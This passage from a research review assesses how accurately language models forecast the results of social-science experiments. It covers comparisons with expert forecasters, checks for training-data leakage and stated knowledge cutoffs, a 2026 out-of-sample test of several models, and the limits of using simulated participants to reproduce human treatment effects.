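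These correlations are weaker evidence of skill at predicting the experiment's main result than they seem. The researchers expected the backlash against angry women that the experiment was built to test. It did not reliably appear, yet their pooled forecast still reached 0.87. Lippert and colleagues explain that the effects of gender were unexpectedly small, so nearly all the variation was between the six ratings. The 24 effects were therefore close to six numbers repeated four times. A forecaster who knew only that an angry colleague seems less warm and more out of control than a calm one could have predicted much of the pattern.

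The comparison is also imprecise. Even if all 24 effects were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation would run from about 0.76 to 0.95, and with closer to six independent effects it would be far wider. The study shows that GPT-4 could forecast in the same range as a group of specialists, but not which was better.

In the second part of the study, the students revised their forecasts. One group could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and the other could search the internet but not use chatbots. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with internet searches. Only the chatbot group's improvement was statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups' improvements was not. The students with the chatbot still finished with a median error more than twice that of GPT-4's own 24 forecasts, which suggests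 that access to a good forecaster does not by itself make people forecast well.

### Field experiments in economics

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, covered a much wider range of studies. They collected 276 papers from leading economics journals, published from 2000 to 2024, that reported field experiments on subjects such as hiring discrimination, student incentives and household finances. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's setting and conclusions. The researchers discarded 377 conclusions that made no sense or did not appear in the papers, which left 1,261.

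Claude then wrote two false alternatives to each conclusion. If a paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. An OpenAI model read the description of the experiment and had to choose among the three options, which appeared in random order. Chen and colleagues repeated each question 20 times. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model first lists the considerations that should decide the answer.

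| Model | Correct, plain question | Correct, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but always picking the hoped-for result would probably score well above that. The three options also help the model by revealing which comparison the researchers thought worth reporting, such as an effect on women in particular. Someone forecasting before the experiment would not have that information. A correct choice also doesn't show whether the model can predict the size of an effect, because Chen and colleagues removed figures, such as a 30% rise in income, from the conclusions.

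The model's accuracy averaged 78% but also varied sharply between conclusions. It was right nearly every time on 71% of them and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so repeating the question corrects very few mistakes. A consistent answer is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If the model tends to stick to one wrong option when it is wrong, an answer it gives nearly every time is correct in about 71 cases out of 89, or 80%.

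Chen and colleagues tested whether subject matter explained the models' failures. They had Claude label each conclusion by topic and by whether its tone was positive or negative, then regressed accuracy on the labels. The clearest pattern concerned ethnicity, where the models were more often right when the conclusion was positive. They conclude that ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas make experiments hard to predict, but their regressions support this only modestly. The labels explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy, and for GPT-4o with chain of thought, the best performer, they explained less than 2% and were not jointly significant. Because most of the failures remain unexplained, a user has no dependable way to recognise a question that the model will get wrong.

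GPT-4o did better on papers published in 2024, after its October 2023 knowledge cutoff, than on papers from any other year. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it was not recalling results from its training data. But economists often circulate papers for years before a journal publishes them, so the training data may still have included some of the findings published in 2024.

No human forecasters took part, so the 78% cannot be compared with an expert's score. It also cannot be compared with the 58% to 86% accuracy in the replication projects, where people answered a different question and chose between two outcomes instead of three.

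### Correlations between personality items

*AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger, Spencer Greenberg and colleagues, compared models with laypeople and academic experts. The task was to predict how strongly people's answers to one personality questionnaire item correlate with their answers to another, so the study involved no treatments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and PersonalityMap, a neural network made for this purpose.

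All three models beat the great majority of individual people, including experts. When the researchers instead used each group's median forecast, the academic experts and PersonalityMap did better on most measures than GPT-4o and the other general-purpose model. The task is easier to learn from text than predicting treatment effects is. Someone who has read many descriptions of anxious people will know that worrying and sleeping badly go together, without knowing what would make an anxious person worry less.

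### How experts might have done

The main archive of 70 experiments had no expert forecasters, so any estimate of how experts would have done must come from studies that tested experts and laypeople on the same results. Those studies suggest that experts' forecasts would probably have correlated with the results about as well as laypeople's did. Pooled online workers ranked the treatments in the key-pressing experiment better than pooled experts did, and in the anger study the two groups of students had correlations of 0.92 and 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the researchers. If GPT-4 ranks effects as well as a crowd of laypeople, it probably comes close to a crowd of experts.

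When models and people forecast the size of effects, the comparison could depend a great deal on which people are chosen. The students' pooled squared error in the anger study was 0.13 or 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the researchers, and the online workers in the key-pressing experiment mainly misjudged the general level of effort. Experts seem to have a better sense of how large effects usually are, at least in kinds of experiment they know. GPT-4's original forecasts in the main archive already had larger errors than the laypeople's, and specialists in survey experiments might have beaten it by more. However, Bowen found that behavioural scientists badly overestimated the effects of nudges, so experts may not always have this advantage.

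All these comparisons use experts' answers to forecasting surveys. None of the studies tested GPT-4 against people who had read the literature, argued about the design and run a pilot, as a team planning a real experiment can. The models worked under similar restrictions and could not look anything up, so the comparisons were reasonably fair. But they compared quick judgements, so the phrase "matches experts" overstates how much they tell a research team deciding whether to trust a model over its own considered view.

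Another problem with finished experiments is that the researchers who write the prompts may know the results and can unintentionally choose wording that moves a forecast towards them. Lippert and colleagues knew the 24 effects when they wrote their prompt, and they guarded against this by committing to a single version. Averaging over many wordings, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did, gives similar protection because no single phrasing determines the forecast. Lippert and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which the model makes its forecasts before the experiment takes place. This would also rule out the possibility that the model had read the results during training. For the main archive, the high correlations for studies unpublished at GPT-4's cutoff make that possibility less likely.

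## Whether the models had already seen the results

Most of the experiments in the previous section ended years before anyone asked a model to predict their results. Many of those results had appeared in papers, news articles and conference websites, any of which could have been in the models' training data. A model could therefore seem to forecast these experiments well by repeating published results, which it could not do for an experiment that nobody has run yet.

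Researchers check for this contamination in several ways, most of which can miss it. The best evidence comes from results that first became public after a model's training ended. Recent models still forecast these results much better than simple rules do.

### Recall, leaks and inference

Suppose a model predicts that the message about doctors will raise willingness to get vaccinated by 4 points, and the health agency finds exactly that. The agency's paper may have been in the model's training data. If the paper appeared after training ended, the data may still have included the abstract of an earlier talk that mentioned a gain of about 4 points. The agency may have tried the message on 200 people first and described this pilot in its pre-registration, which the researcher pasted into the prompt. Or the training data may have covered dozens of other vaccination messages, and the model predicted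 that this one would work about as well.

A model that has read the paper or its abstract has seen the answer, while one that estimates from other messages is forecasting in the ordinary sense. Pilots are harder to classify. The test is whether someone who needs a forecast would have the same information. An agency deciding whether to run the full experiment has its pilot results and ought to use them, so a forecast based on a pilot is legitimate, though a researcher without a pilot should not expect the same accuracy. A forecast based on a talk about the full experiment is not legitimate, because no such talk could have been given before the experiment was run.

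Early disclosures of results can be hard to find. Vivalt looked for experiments whose results first became public in 2026, but findings from some candidates had already appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or a programme report. One paper on trade unions had been presented under a different title, so a search for the final title could have missed the talk.

### When accuracy carries over to new experiments

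Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, an econometric guide to using these models in research, set out the condition that a forecasting test has to meet. They call it "no training leakage". A model's average error in a test matches its average error on the experiments the researcher cares about only if the choice of test experiments has no link with what is in the training data, or if any such link makes no difference to accuracy. In simplified notation,

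error in the test − error on the target experiments = average of (w − 1) × ℓ.

The average is taken over the target experiments. For each one, ℓ is the model's error and w is the factor by which the test over-represents that experiment because of its link with the training data. If the test over-represents experiments the model has seen, and the model's errors on them are small, the right-hand side is negative and the model looks more accurate on the test than it is on the target experiments.

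For example, suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model predicts vaccination experiments in general. One in five of these experiments is in the training data, and the model recalls their results perfectly. Its MSE on the rest is 0.040, so its MSE on all of them is 0.032. The researcher tests it on well-known experiments, three in five of which are in the training data, and measures an MSE of 0.016. Here w is 3 for experiments in the training data (60% divided by 20%) and 0.5 for the others (40% divided by 80%). The formula gives 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) × 0.040 = −0.016, which is the measured MSE minus the MSE on all vaccination experiments. For an experiment that nobody has run, the model has no result to recall, so the expected MSE is 0.040, two and a half times the measured one.

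Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage in material that economists use. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Few bills pass, so always answering "no" would have been right more often (92.6% and 94.0%), which makes this accuracy weaker evidence of recall than it sounds. In a more convincing test, they gave GPT-4o only the first half of each description, and it completed 344 of them word for word.

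Telling the model to ignore later information hardly helped. When instructed to disregard anything after the bill's introduction, GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions exactly. On 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. A failed completion also doesn't prove that a text was absent from the training data, since a model can benefit from a text without being able to reproduce it. For experiments, having learned the direction of one effect may be enough to improve a forecast.

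Ludwig and colleagues say the surest remedy is to test a model with public weights only on documents that appeared after the weights were released. Confidential documents that were never public also work, as does a random sample from a known collection, but the sample supports conclusions only about that collection. In the vaccination example, a random sample of all the experiments would correctly give an MSE of 0.032 for that set, but this would be too optimistic for the next experiment. Ludwig and colleagues are warier of closed models such as the GPT and Claude families, because their developers don't disclose the training data and may keep adjusting the models.

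### Splitting the archive by date

The archive of 70 survey experiments contains studies from before and after GPT-4's cutoff. In the preprint, Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4's predictions correlated with the results at 0.74 for studies that were public before the cutoff and 0.90 for those that were not. If GPT-4's accuracy came mainly from recall, the older studies should have had the higher correlation. The final version by Ashokkumar and colleagues also reports high correlations for the later studies.

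The 0.90 is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict results it has not read. The gap between the two figures is much weaker evidence that recall played no part in the 0.74, because they come from different experiments. As with the megastudies, a forecaster whose errors stay the same size gets a higher correlation when the true effects are more spread out. The correlation is 0.74 when the true effects vary 1.1 times as much as the forecaster's errors, and 0.90 when they vary 2.1 times as much. A forecaster with no recall would therefore go from 0.74 to 0.90 if the effects in the later studies were nearly twice as spread out. It is also possible that recall raised GPT-4's correlation on the older studies from, say, 0.65 to 0.74, since the comparison would look the same.

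Human forecasts could help show whether a model does worse on studies published after its training cutoff because they are harder to predict or because it can't recall their results. If the later studies are harder, laypeople would do worse on them too. If the model's lead over laypeople also shrank, recall probably accounted for part of its earlier lead.

A model could have seen a result from the date anyone first disclosed it, which can be long before publication. This was less of a concern in the study of anger at work. The experiment ran between March and June 2021, but none of its 24 effects had been disclosed in any form when Lippert and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict them. GPT-4's training data could have included older research on anger, but that research would not have shown that the main finding would mostly fail to replicate.

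### What a stated cutoff guarantees

A split by date is only as reliable as the cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. A stated cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and the developer may later train the model on newer feedback from users.

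Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that the date could have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a visit. Still, the example shows that whether a model denies knowledge of an event can depend on the cutoff stated in the prompt.

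They recommend using only events after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Even information about events after the release can reach the model if the developer later adds recent facts to its standing instructions. For example, the instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

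A model's knowledge can also end earlier than its developer states. *Dated Data* (2024) traced such mismatches partly to web archives, which can contain material older than the archive's date, and to problems with removing duplicate pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the effective end of reliable knowledge for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at September 2023. OpenAI had declared a later date, and the model's own output gave September 2021.

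A forecasting test is still valid if a model's knowledge ends early, since the model is only less likely to recall the results. But measuring where that knowledge ends shows only when the model's general knowledge of events becomes sparse, so it cannot rule out that the training data included one economics paper from the following spring.

Giving the model a search engine adds risks. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 and found one, supposedly from January 2024, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Researchers who test forecasts of experiments therefore usually switch off web access, even though a real forecaster would look things up.

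### Asking the model what it recognises

Researchers can also show a model the materials of a study and ask it to name the paper or its authors. A correct answer suggests that the model has seen the study, but doesn't prove it. Researchers tend to stay with one subject, so a model trained on other work about vaccination messages might guess who wrote a paper it has never seen. A wrong answer doesn't rule out that the model has seen the study, because a model can reproduce a finding without being able to name its source.

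Models seldom recognise the studies they are tested on. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition on published experiments, asked models for the exact titles of the source papers. Open-weight models were right 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%. Recognition did not seem to affect how well a model matched the human data. Exact titles are hard to recall, though, so these rates probably understate how much the models knew about the studies.

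*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that a model could recognise a famous study without reproducing its results, or the reverse. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Two models usually identified the game but did not behave like the human players. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, reproduced Joshua Knobe's results on when people call a side effect intentional, without reliably identifying the study. A model that recalls a finding may still fail to simulate it, because it has to turn an average result into the behaviour of individual participants. Recall is a greater danger in direct forecasts, which don't require this step.

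A statistical test avoids asking the model anything. *Centaur* (2024), a language model trained on human choices from a large collection of psychology experiments, came with a check on whether the experiments' texts were already familiar. The check adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to successive words and fits the curve

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx)),

where x is the position in the text. If the model has memorised the text, the first few words are enough to make the rest nearly certain. The curve then flattens early, which gives a large B. None of the experiments crossed the threshold for suspicion. But the test detects memory of particular wording. It would miss a model that had read about the same finding in a textbook, in different words.

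### Altered versions of known experiments

If a model is only reciting a famous result, changing the names, objects and setting should make the result disappear. Horton and colleagues used this logic when they varied the snow-shovel question, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) applied it more systematically. Bose ran classic experiments in a textbook version and in an altered version with the same structure but invented content. For each version, the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task.

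One of the altered experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant says which of three lines matches another line after several planted participants have all given the same wrong answer. About 37% of human answers follow the group. In the altered version, the models matched strings of symbols instead of lines. Some prompts also described the participant as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony.

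| Wrong answers that followed the group | Experiment not named | Named | Named, with agreeable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, textbook version | 0% | 83% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b, altered version | 0% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, textbook version | 0% | 0.4% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, altered version | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Neither model conformed on either version unless the prompt named the experiment. When gpt-oss-120b did conform, it often stated the correct answer and then overrode it. Llama's rate fell from 46% to 4%, as one would expect if it had learned this particular experiment but no general rule about groups. Bose also offers a simpler explanation, that the word "conformity" in the prompt may work as an instruction to conform. Either way, a researcher who names the experiment in the prompt may get the famous result from simulated participants that would not otherwise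 produce it.

Altering an experiment to test for recall can also change the task, as the results on anchoring show. People who see an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity tend to give an answer close to it. With real quantities, gpt-oss-120b ignored the number completely, and with invented commodities it followed the number almost entirely. Recall would have produced the opposite pattern, but the two versions were different tasks. A model that knows the real quantity doesn't need the number, whereas for an invented commodity the number is the only information available, so using it is reasonable.

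Bose compared both versions with human results from the original kinds of experiment. A gap between the versions could therefore reflect recall or a difference that people would also show, and telling which requires new human data. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that different models gave very different answers to new items, and recommend checking models against people for every new application.

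### Results first released in 2026

Vivalt's study, published in November 2026, is the broadest test so far of direct forecasts on results that the models are unlikely to have seen. It covers experiments whose plans were listed in the public registries of the American Economic Association or the Open Science Framework, and whose first public findings came out in 2026. The topics include AI tutoring, discrimination in nursing-home admissions and savings in Kenya. Of the 39 eligible papers, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

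Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the forecasting questions from the registered plans, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Neither received the finished papers. A separate step extracted the papers' results and matched them to the questions, and the reviewers who judged the matches did not see the forecasts. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and gave every paper equal weight, so that a paper with 300 questions would not count more than one with three.

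Each model could be scored only on papers released after its stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, this meant 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The older models answered the same questions.

| Forecast | Stated training cutoff | MSE on the 21 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
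| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | none | 0.035 |
| Always zero | none | 0.040 |

Astra's MSE was 39% lower than that of predicting the other papers' average and 47% lower than that of always predicting zero. Its median absolute error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for the other papers' average. For a yes/no question that splits people evenly, 0.053 SD is less than 3 percentage points.

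Astra's stated cutoff was 30 April and its test papers begin in May, so there is no gap between them, as Paleka and colleagues recommend there should be. But the table shows that Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, and its training data ended eight months before the first of these papers came out. Recall of results that leaked in early 2026 therefore could not explain Opus 4.6's accuracy.

Four papers from January provide a similar check. Their effects were very large, and Vivalt's averages imply that always predicting zero had an MSE of about 0.34 on them. GPT-5.5's MSE was about 0.03, but it might have seen the results, because its stated cutoff fell only a month before the papers started to appear. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff more than a year earlier, did almost as well, with an MSE of about 0.04. Both models could evidently work out from the plans that these interventions would have unusually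 large effects.

### Looking for leaks in the 2026 papers

To screen the papers, Vivalt first searched for the date when each one became public, then checked whether particular findings had been disclosed earlier in companion papers, conference programmes, seminar abstracts, authors' CVs or the press. If any outcome had leaked, Vivalt excluded the whole paper. Finally, the models had to report any result they recalled while forecasting. They reported none for the 39 papers, though they did recall some results from papers Vivalt had already excluded.

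This last finding shows that the question about recall can catch some leaks, but not that it catches all of them. A model may fail to report something that another prompt would bring out, as when GPT-4o denied knowing of the Biden–Xi meeting. Vivalt notes that models from different companies would all have had to fail to report the same leaked result, which makes an undetected leak less likely but not impossible.

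Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, one at a time, until about half were gone. A leaked result should produce a suspiciously small error, so if a few leaked papers explained a model's good score, its advantage should disappear once they were removed. Every model still had a lower MSE than the average of the other remaining papers. The test is severe in that it removes accurate predictions made without a leak along with any leaked results. However, it would not remove a paper on which a leak had helped only a little, for instance by revealing the direction of a large effect whose size the model still predicted poorly.

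The prompts themselves contained some information about results. Three of the 21 papers had registered plans that included pilot findings, and these three supplied 611 of the 862 questions. The plan for the nursing-home study, for example, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in pilot responses. Without the three papers, Astra's MSE was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for predicting the other papers' average and 0.044 for predicting zero. Its relative advantage was about the same as across all 21 papers, so the pilot findings do not explain the overall result.

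The registered plans could still reveal results, because researchers sometimes revise a plan after they have begun to see their data. One plan in the collection dates from May 2026, and Vivalt had to remove tables of platform use and other statistics from it before giving it to the models. A check of the supplied plans found no main results, but a revision can also hint at results, for example by adding an outcome that turned out to be interesting.

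### How sure the models were, and which questions remained

The models' stated uncertainty was also informative. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell within the forecast's 10th to 90th percentile range, which is statistically indistinguishable from the intended 80%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, with only 65.3% of results in range. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a researcher can use the width to tell which forecasts to trust less. By contrast, the confidence of human forecasters on the prediction platform was a misleading guide to their accuracy.

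These figures describe a selected set of questions. Claude Opus 5 wrote 14,103 questions, and Vivalt could use only about a tenth of them. Most of the rest had no unique numerical match in the finished paper. Others were unusable because the result could not be standardised or did not match the question closely enough.

Papers may leave out an outcome because the experiment had no effect on it. If so, the remaining questions have larger effects on average than a complete set would, and always predicting zero looks less accurate than it should. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem in forecasts of world events. In 2021, nobody knew whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster asked this in a 2025 test can deduce that the answer is no, because the testers must already know the outcome and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a model told that it will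 face only reported results could guess that something worth reporting had happened. This clue is much weaker, and Vivalt's models were not told how the questions would be filtered, but the clue would not exist for a real planned experiment.

The studies were also unusually well documented, since Vivalt needed plans detailed enough to yield precise questions. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, although the pattern varied between models and sources. An official with a two-line description of a proposed policy should expect larger errors. The most recent set has only 21 papers, too few to rank the five best models, whose scores are very close.

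The larger gap is that no people forecast the same questions, so we don't know how well economists who read the same plans would have done. The nearest substitute is Vivalt's predictions, which were based on past studies of the same intervention and outcome. Once rescaled to allow for the larger effects in the older research, these predictions had an MSE of 0.035, compared with Astra's 0.021, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

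### Forecasts made before the results exist

The most reliable comparison would be the stricter test that Lippert and colleagues recommend, in which a group of experts and the model forecast the same experiments before anyone knows the results. Their own study comes closest among the comparisons with experts, because its effects were unpublished. But they already knew the results and had not pre-registered the test of the models, and all 24 effects came from one experiment.

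Others have run parts of such a contest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared models with managers and investors at predicting the success of crowdfunding projects whose outcomes were still undecided, but these were business ventures, not experiments. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts of a randomised trial before its results were known, but all 77 forecasters were human.

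That trial tested whether access to language models helped 153 novices complete three laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 12% to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with language models added. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and were the least accurate group although they knew the most about the work.

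A model's forecast would also have been informative, especially since published expert opinion might have led the model to the same mistake. A series of trials, unlike a single one, could show whether models or experts forecast better in general. Researchers could start with the Social Science Prediction Platform that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied. Giving each new survey to several models on the day it opens and storing the dated answers would cost very little.

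## Experiments re-run with simulated participants

Vivalt forecast the results of the 2026 papers by asking models for them directly. Many researchers prefer to simulate the participants, because that gives them a full set of answers to analyse like human data. To test the method, they re-run finished experiments with simulated participants and check whether the effects found in humans reappear. If enough of them do, the researchers go on to simulate experiments that nobody has run on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate".

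Simulated participants reproduce about three-quarters of published main effects. They also show significant effects in most cases where people showed none, which makes the first figure much less impressive.

### Effects that return, and effects that people never showed

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) re-ran 154 published scenario experiments with GPT-4 in place of the human participants. In a scenario experiment, participants read about an invented situation and say how they would react. Li Ning says in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that the team chose this type of experiment because even human participants need no personal experience of the scenario.

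The simulated samples reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 76% of 618 main effects and 47% of 138 interactions. A main effect is the overall difference that a treatment makes. An interaction is a difference between effects, as when a vaccination message has a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans. The published version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Across its three models, the share of main effects reproduced ranged from 73% to 81%.

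*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found much the same in research on media effects. Simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects, again 76%, but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions also replicate less often than main effects in studies with human participants, partly because detecting them takes larger samples.

Only 19% of the confidence intervals from GPT-4's simulated participants contained the original effect, and most of the simulated effects were too large. When the original study had found no significant effect, the simulated participants showed one 72% of the time. In the published version, this figure ranged from 68% to 83%, depending on the model.

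So GPT-4's simulation produced a significant result nearly as often when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. Suppose a researcher plans 100 tests, and people would show a significant effect in 80 of them. If the 76% applies to those 80, the simulation would reproduce about 61. It would also produce significant effects in about 14 of the other 20. Of these 75 simulated effects, 61 (81%) would be right, barely more than the 80% the researcher could have assumed without running the simulation.

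Some of the original human studies may have found null results because they were too small to detect real effects, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 72%. Li Ning's explanation is that people are distracted and differ from one another, whereas repeated calls to one model are "essentially the same". Simulated participants therefore vary too little within each group, and the differences between groups are too large.

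A test statistic shows how much this matters. With n participants in each of two groups and a standardised effect d,

t = d × √(n/2),

and a result is conventionally significant when t exceeds about 2. Suppose a message moves people by 0.05 SD. With 200 people per group, t is 0.5, so the study would probably report no effect. If simulated answers shift by the same amount but have a fifth of the spread, d becomes 0.25 and t becomes 2.5. Adding simulated participants costs almost nothing and pushes t higher still, so significance in a simulation is a poor guide to whether people would respond.

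Reproduction rates fell sharply for experiments on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where the models tended to give ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. The team also knew the original findings when it adapted the experimental materials, adding explanations where a model struggled, and could have steered the model towards those findings. The models' training data may also have included accounts of some of the experiments, which had appeared in leading journals over the previous decade.

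Saynova and Hansson (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used simulated samples to predict which published findings would replicate with people. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of findings predicted to replicate that did so with the share of replicable findings that were correctly predicted. The best model, Mistral 7B, scored 77%, and GPT-4o scored 67%. Predicting that every finding would replicate would also score 67% if half of them did. They also found that a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the variation in the answers and biased the estimated effects.

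### A game that people and models play differently

In the 11–20 money request game, each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, to earn 39, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. Each shekel lower means that the player has thought one step further ahead.

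Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models and compared the choices with those of the 108 people in the original experiment. The typical person asked for 17. The advanced models other than GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's choices were more spread out than people's.

The models also responded wrongly to changes in the rules, which is worse for estimating treatment effects. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then choose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices. In another variant, asking for less than 20 carries a fixed cost whatever the other player does. People's choices hardly change, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed markedly. Depending on the model, a simulated experiment could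 have missed a real effect or shown a false one.

Translating the instructions from English into Chinese made GPT-4 reason fewer steps ahead. Showing models examples of human choices helped a little. Only a version of GPT-4o trained further on human results matched the distribution of human choices, and Gao and colleagues believe it merely copied those results.

They chose this game partly because it is less famous than other games that test the same kind of reasoning. The models could not recite its instructions but recited those of the classic games perfectly, and earlier studies had found human-like or better reasoning in one of those classics. Recall may therefore explain some of the earlier successes. The models date from early 2024 or before, and one game can't show how well simulation works in general. But a researcher who picked any of these models for its success in the famous games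 would have been misled about its performance in this one.

### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

Researchers who simulate a new experiment have no effect measured in people to compare with, so they often check that the simulated answers resemble real ones. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Zonghan Li and Feng Ji used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries to test whether that check works. The experiment had randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, through an optional task that led to the planting of up to eight trees. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

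Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small, cheap models. Each prompt described one person's age, gender, country, education, possessions and politics, and gave that person's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause climate change. Prompts for people in a treatment group also contained the intervention. Li and Ji compared the models with two regressions fitted to the human data.

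The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, with an average error 1.07 times as large, but their average error on treatment effects was 2.10 times as large. Someone planning a new experiment could not use the regressions instead, because they were fitted to data from real participants. Countries with more realistic simulated answers were not much more likely to have accurate simulated effects, as the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

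Li and Ji then chose prompts by how well they predicted the control group's answers, as a careful user might. One prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. Another had the model reason from the person's values to their beliefs, then to a sense of obligation, and then to an answer. The table gives errors in points on the 100-point scale. The last column gives the correlation between a person's belief and action, for GPT-4o-mini only.

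| | Error on individuals | Error on treatment effects | Belief–action correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 | 0.39 |
| Six similar people added | 22.8 to 25.0 | higher than with profile only in 8 of 9 comparisons | 0.49 |
| Reasoning from values | better or worse, depending on model and outcome | 5.4 to 5.8 | 0.75 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 | |
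| Real participants | | | 0.11 |

The prompt that added similar people gave the most realistic answers in all three models, so a user judging only by realism would have picked it. Yet it usually made the treatment effects less accurate. Claude's error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The prompt that reasoned from values reduced the error in effects in 8 of 9 comparisons, but the same user would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

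The models also overstated the link between attitudes and action. Real participants who believed more strongly in climate change did only slightly more of the task, whereas simulated participants with stronger beliefs were much more likely to act. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of an intervention, simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated action showed no consistent pattern.

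This can explain only part of the error. The prompt that had the model reason from values produced the closest link between belief and action, yet it also gave the most accurate estimates of effects. Telling GPT-4o-mini that belief need not lead to action made its estimates of the effects on action less accurate for all three interventions that Li and Ji tried.

The gap between realism and accurate effects also appeared in two other climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and one with 14,837 people in 27 countries. Li and Ji warn that larger or newer models might behave differently, and that attitudes and actions may be more closely linked on other subjects. But their argument against relying on realism applies to models of any size, because using realism as a substitute for a known effect requires evidence that more realistic simulations also predict effects more accurately.

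### What a match with a human effect is worth

Comparing simulated effects with human effects avoids this problem but can still make a simulation look better than it is. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines a common test for a match. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 0.20 SD, and the simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap between the simulated and human effects lies entirely within that margin.

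Shao and colleagues asked how often a forecast of zero would pass the same test. If b is the human effect and SE its standard error, zero passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin.

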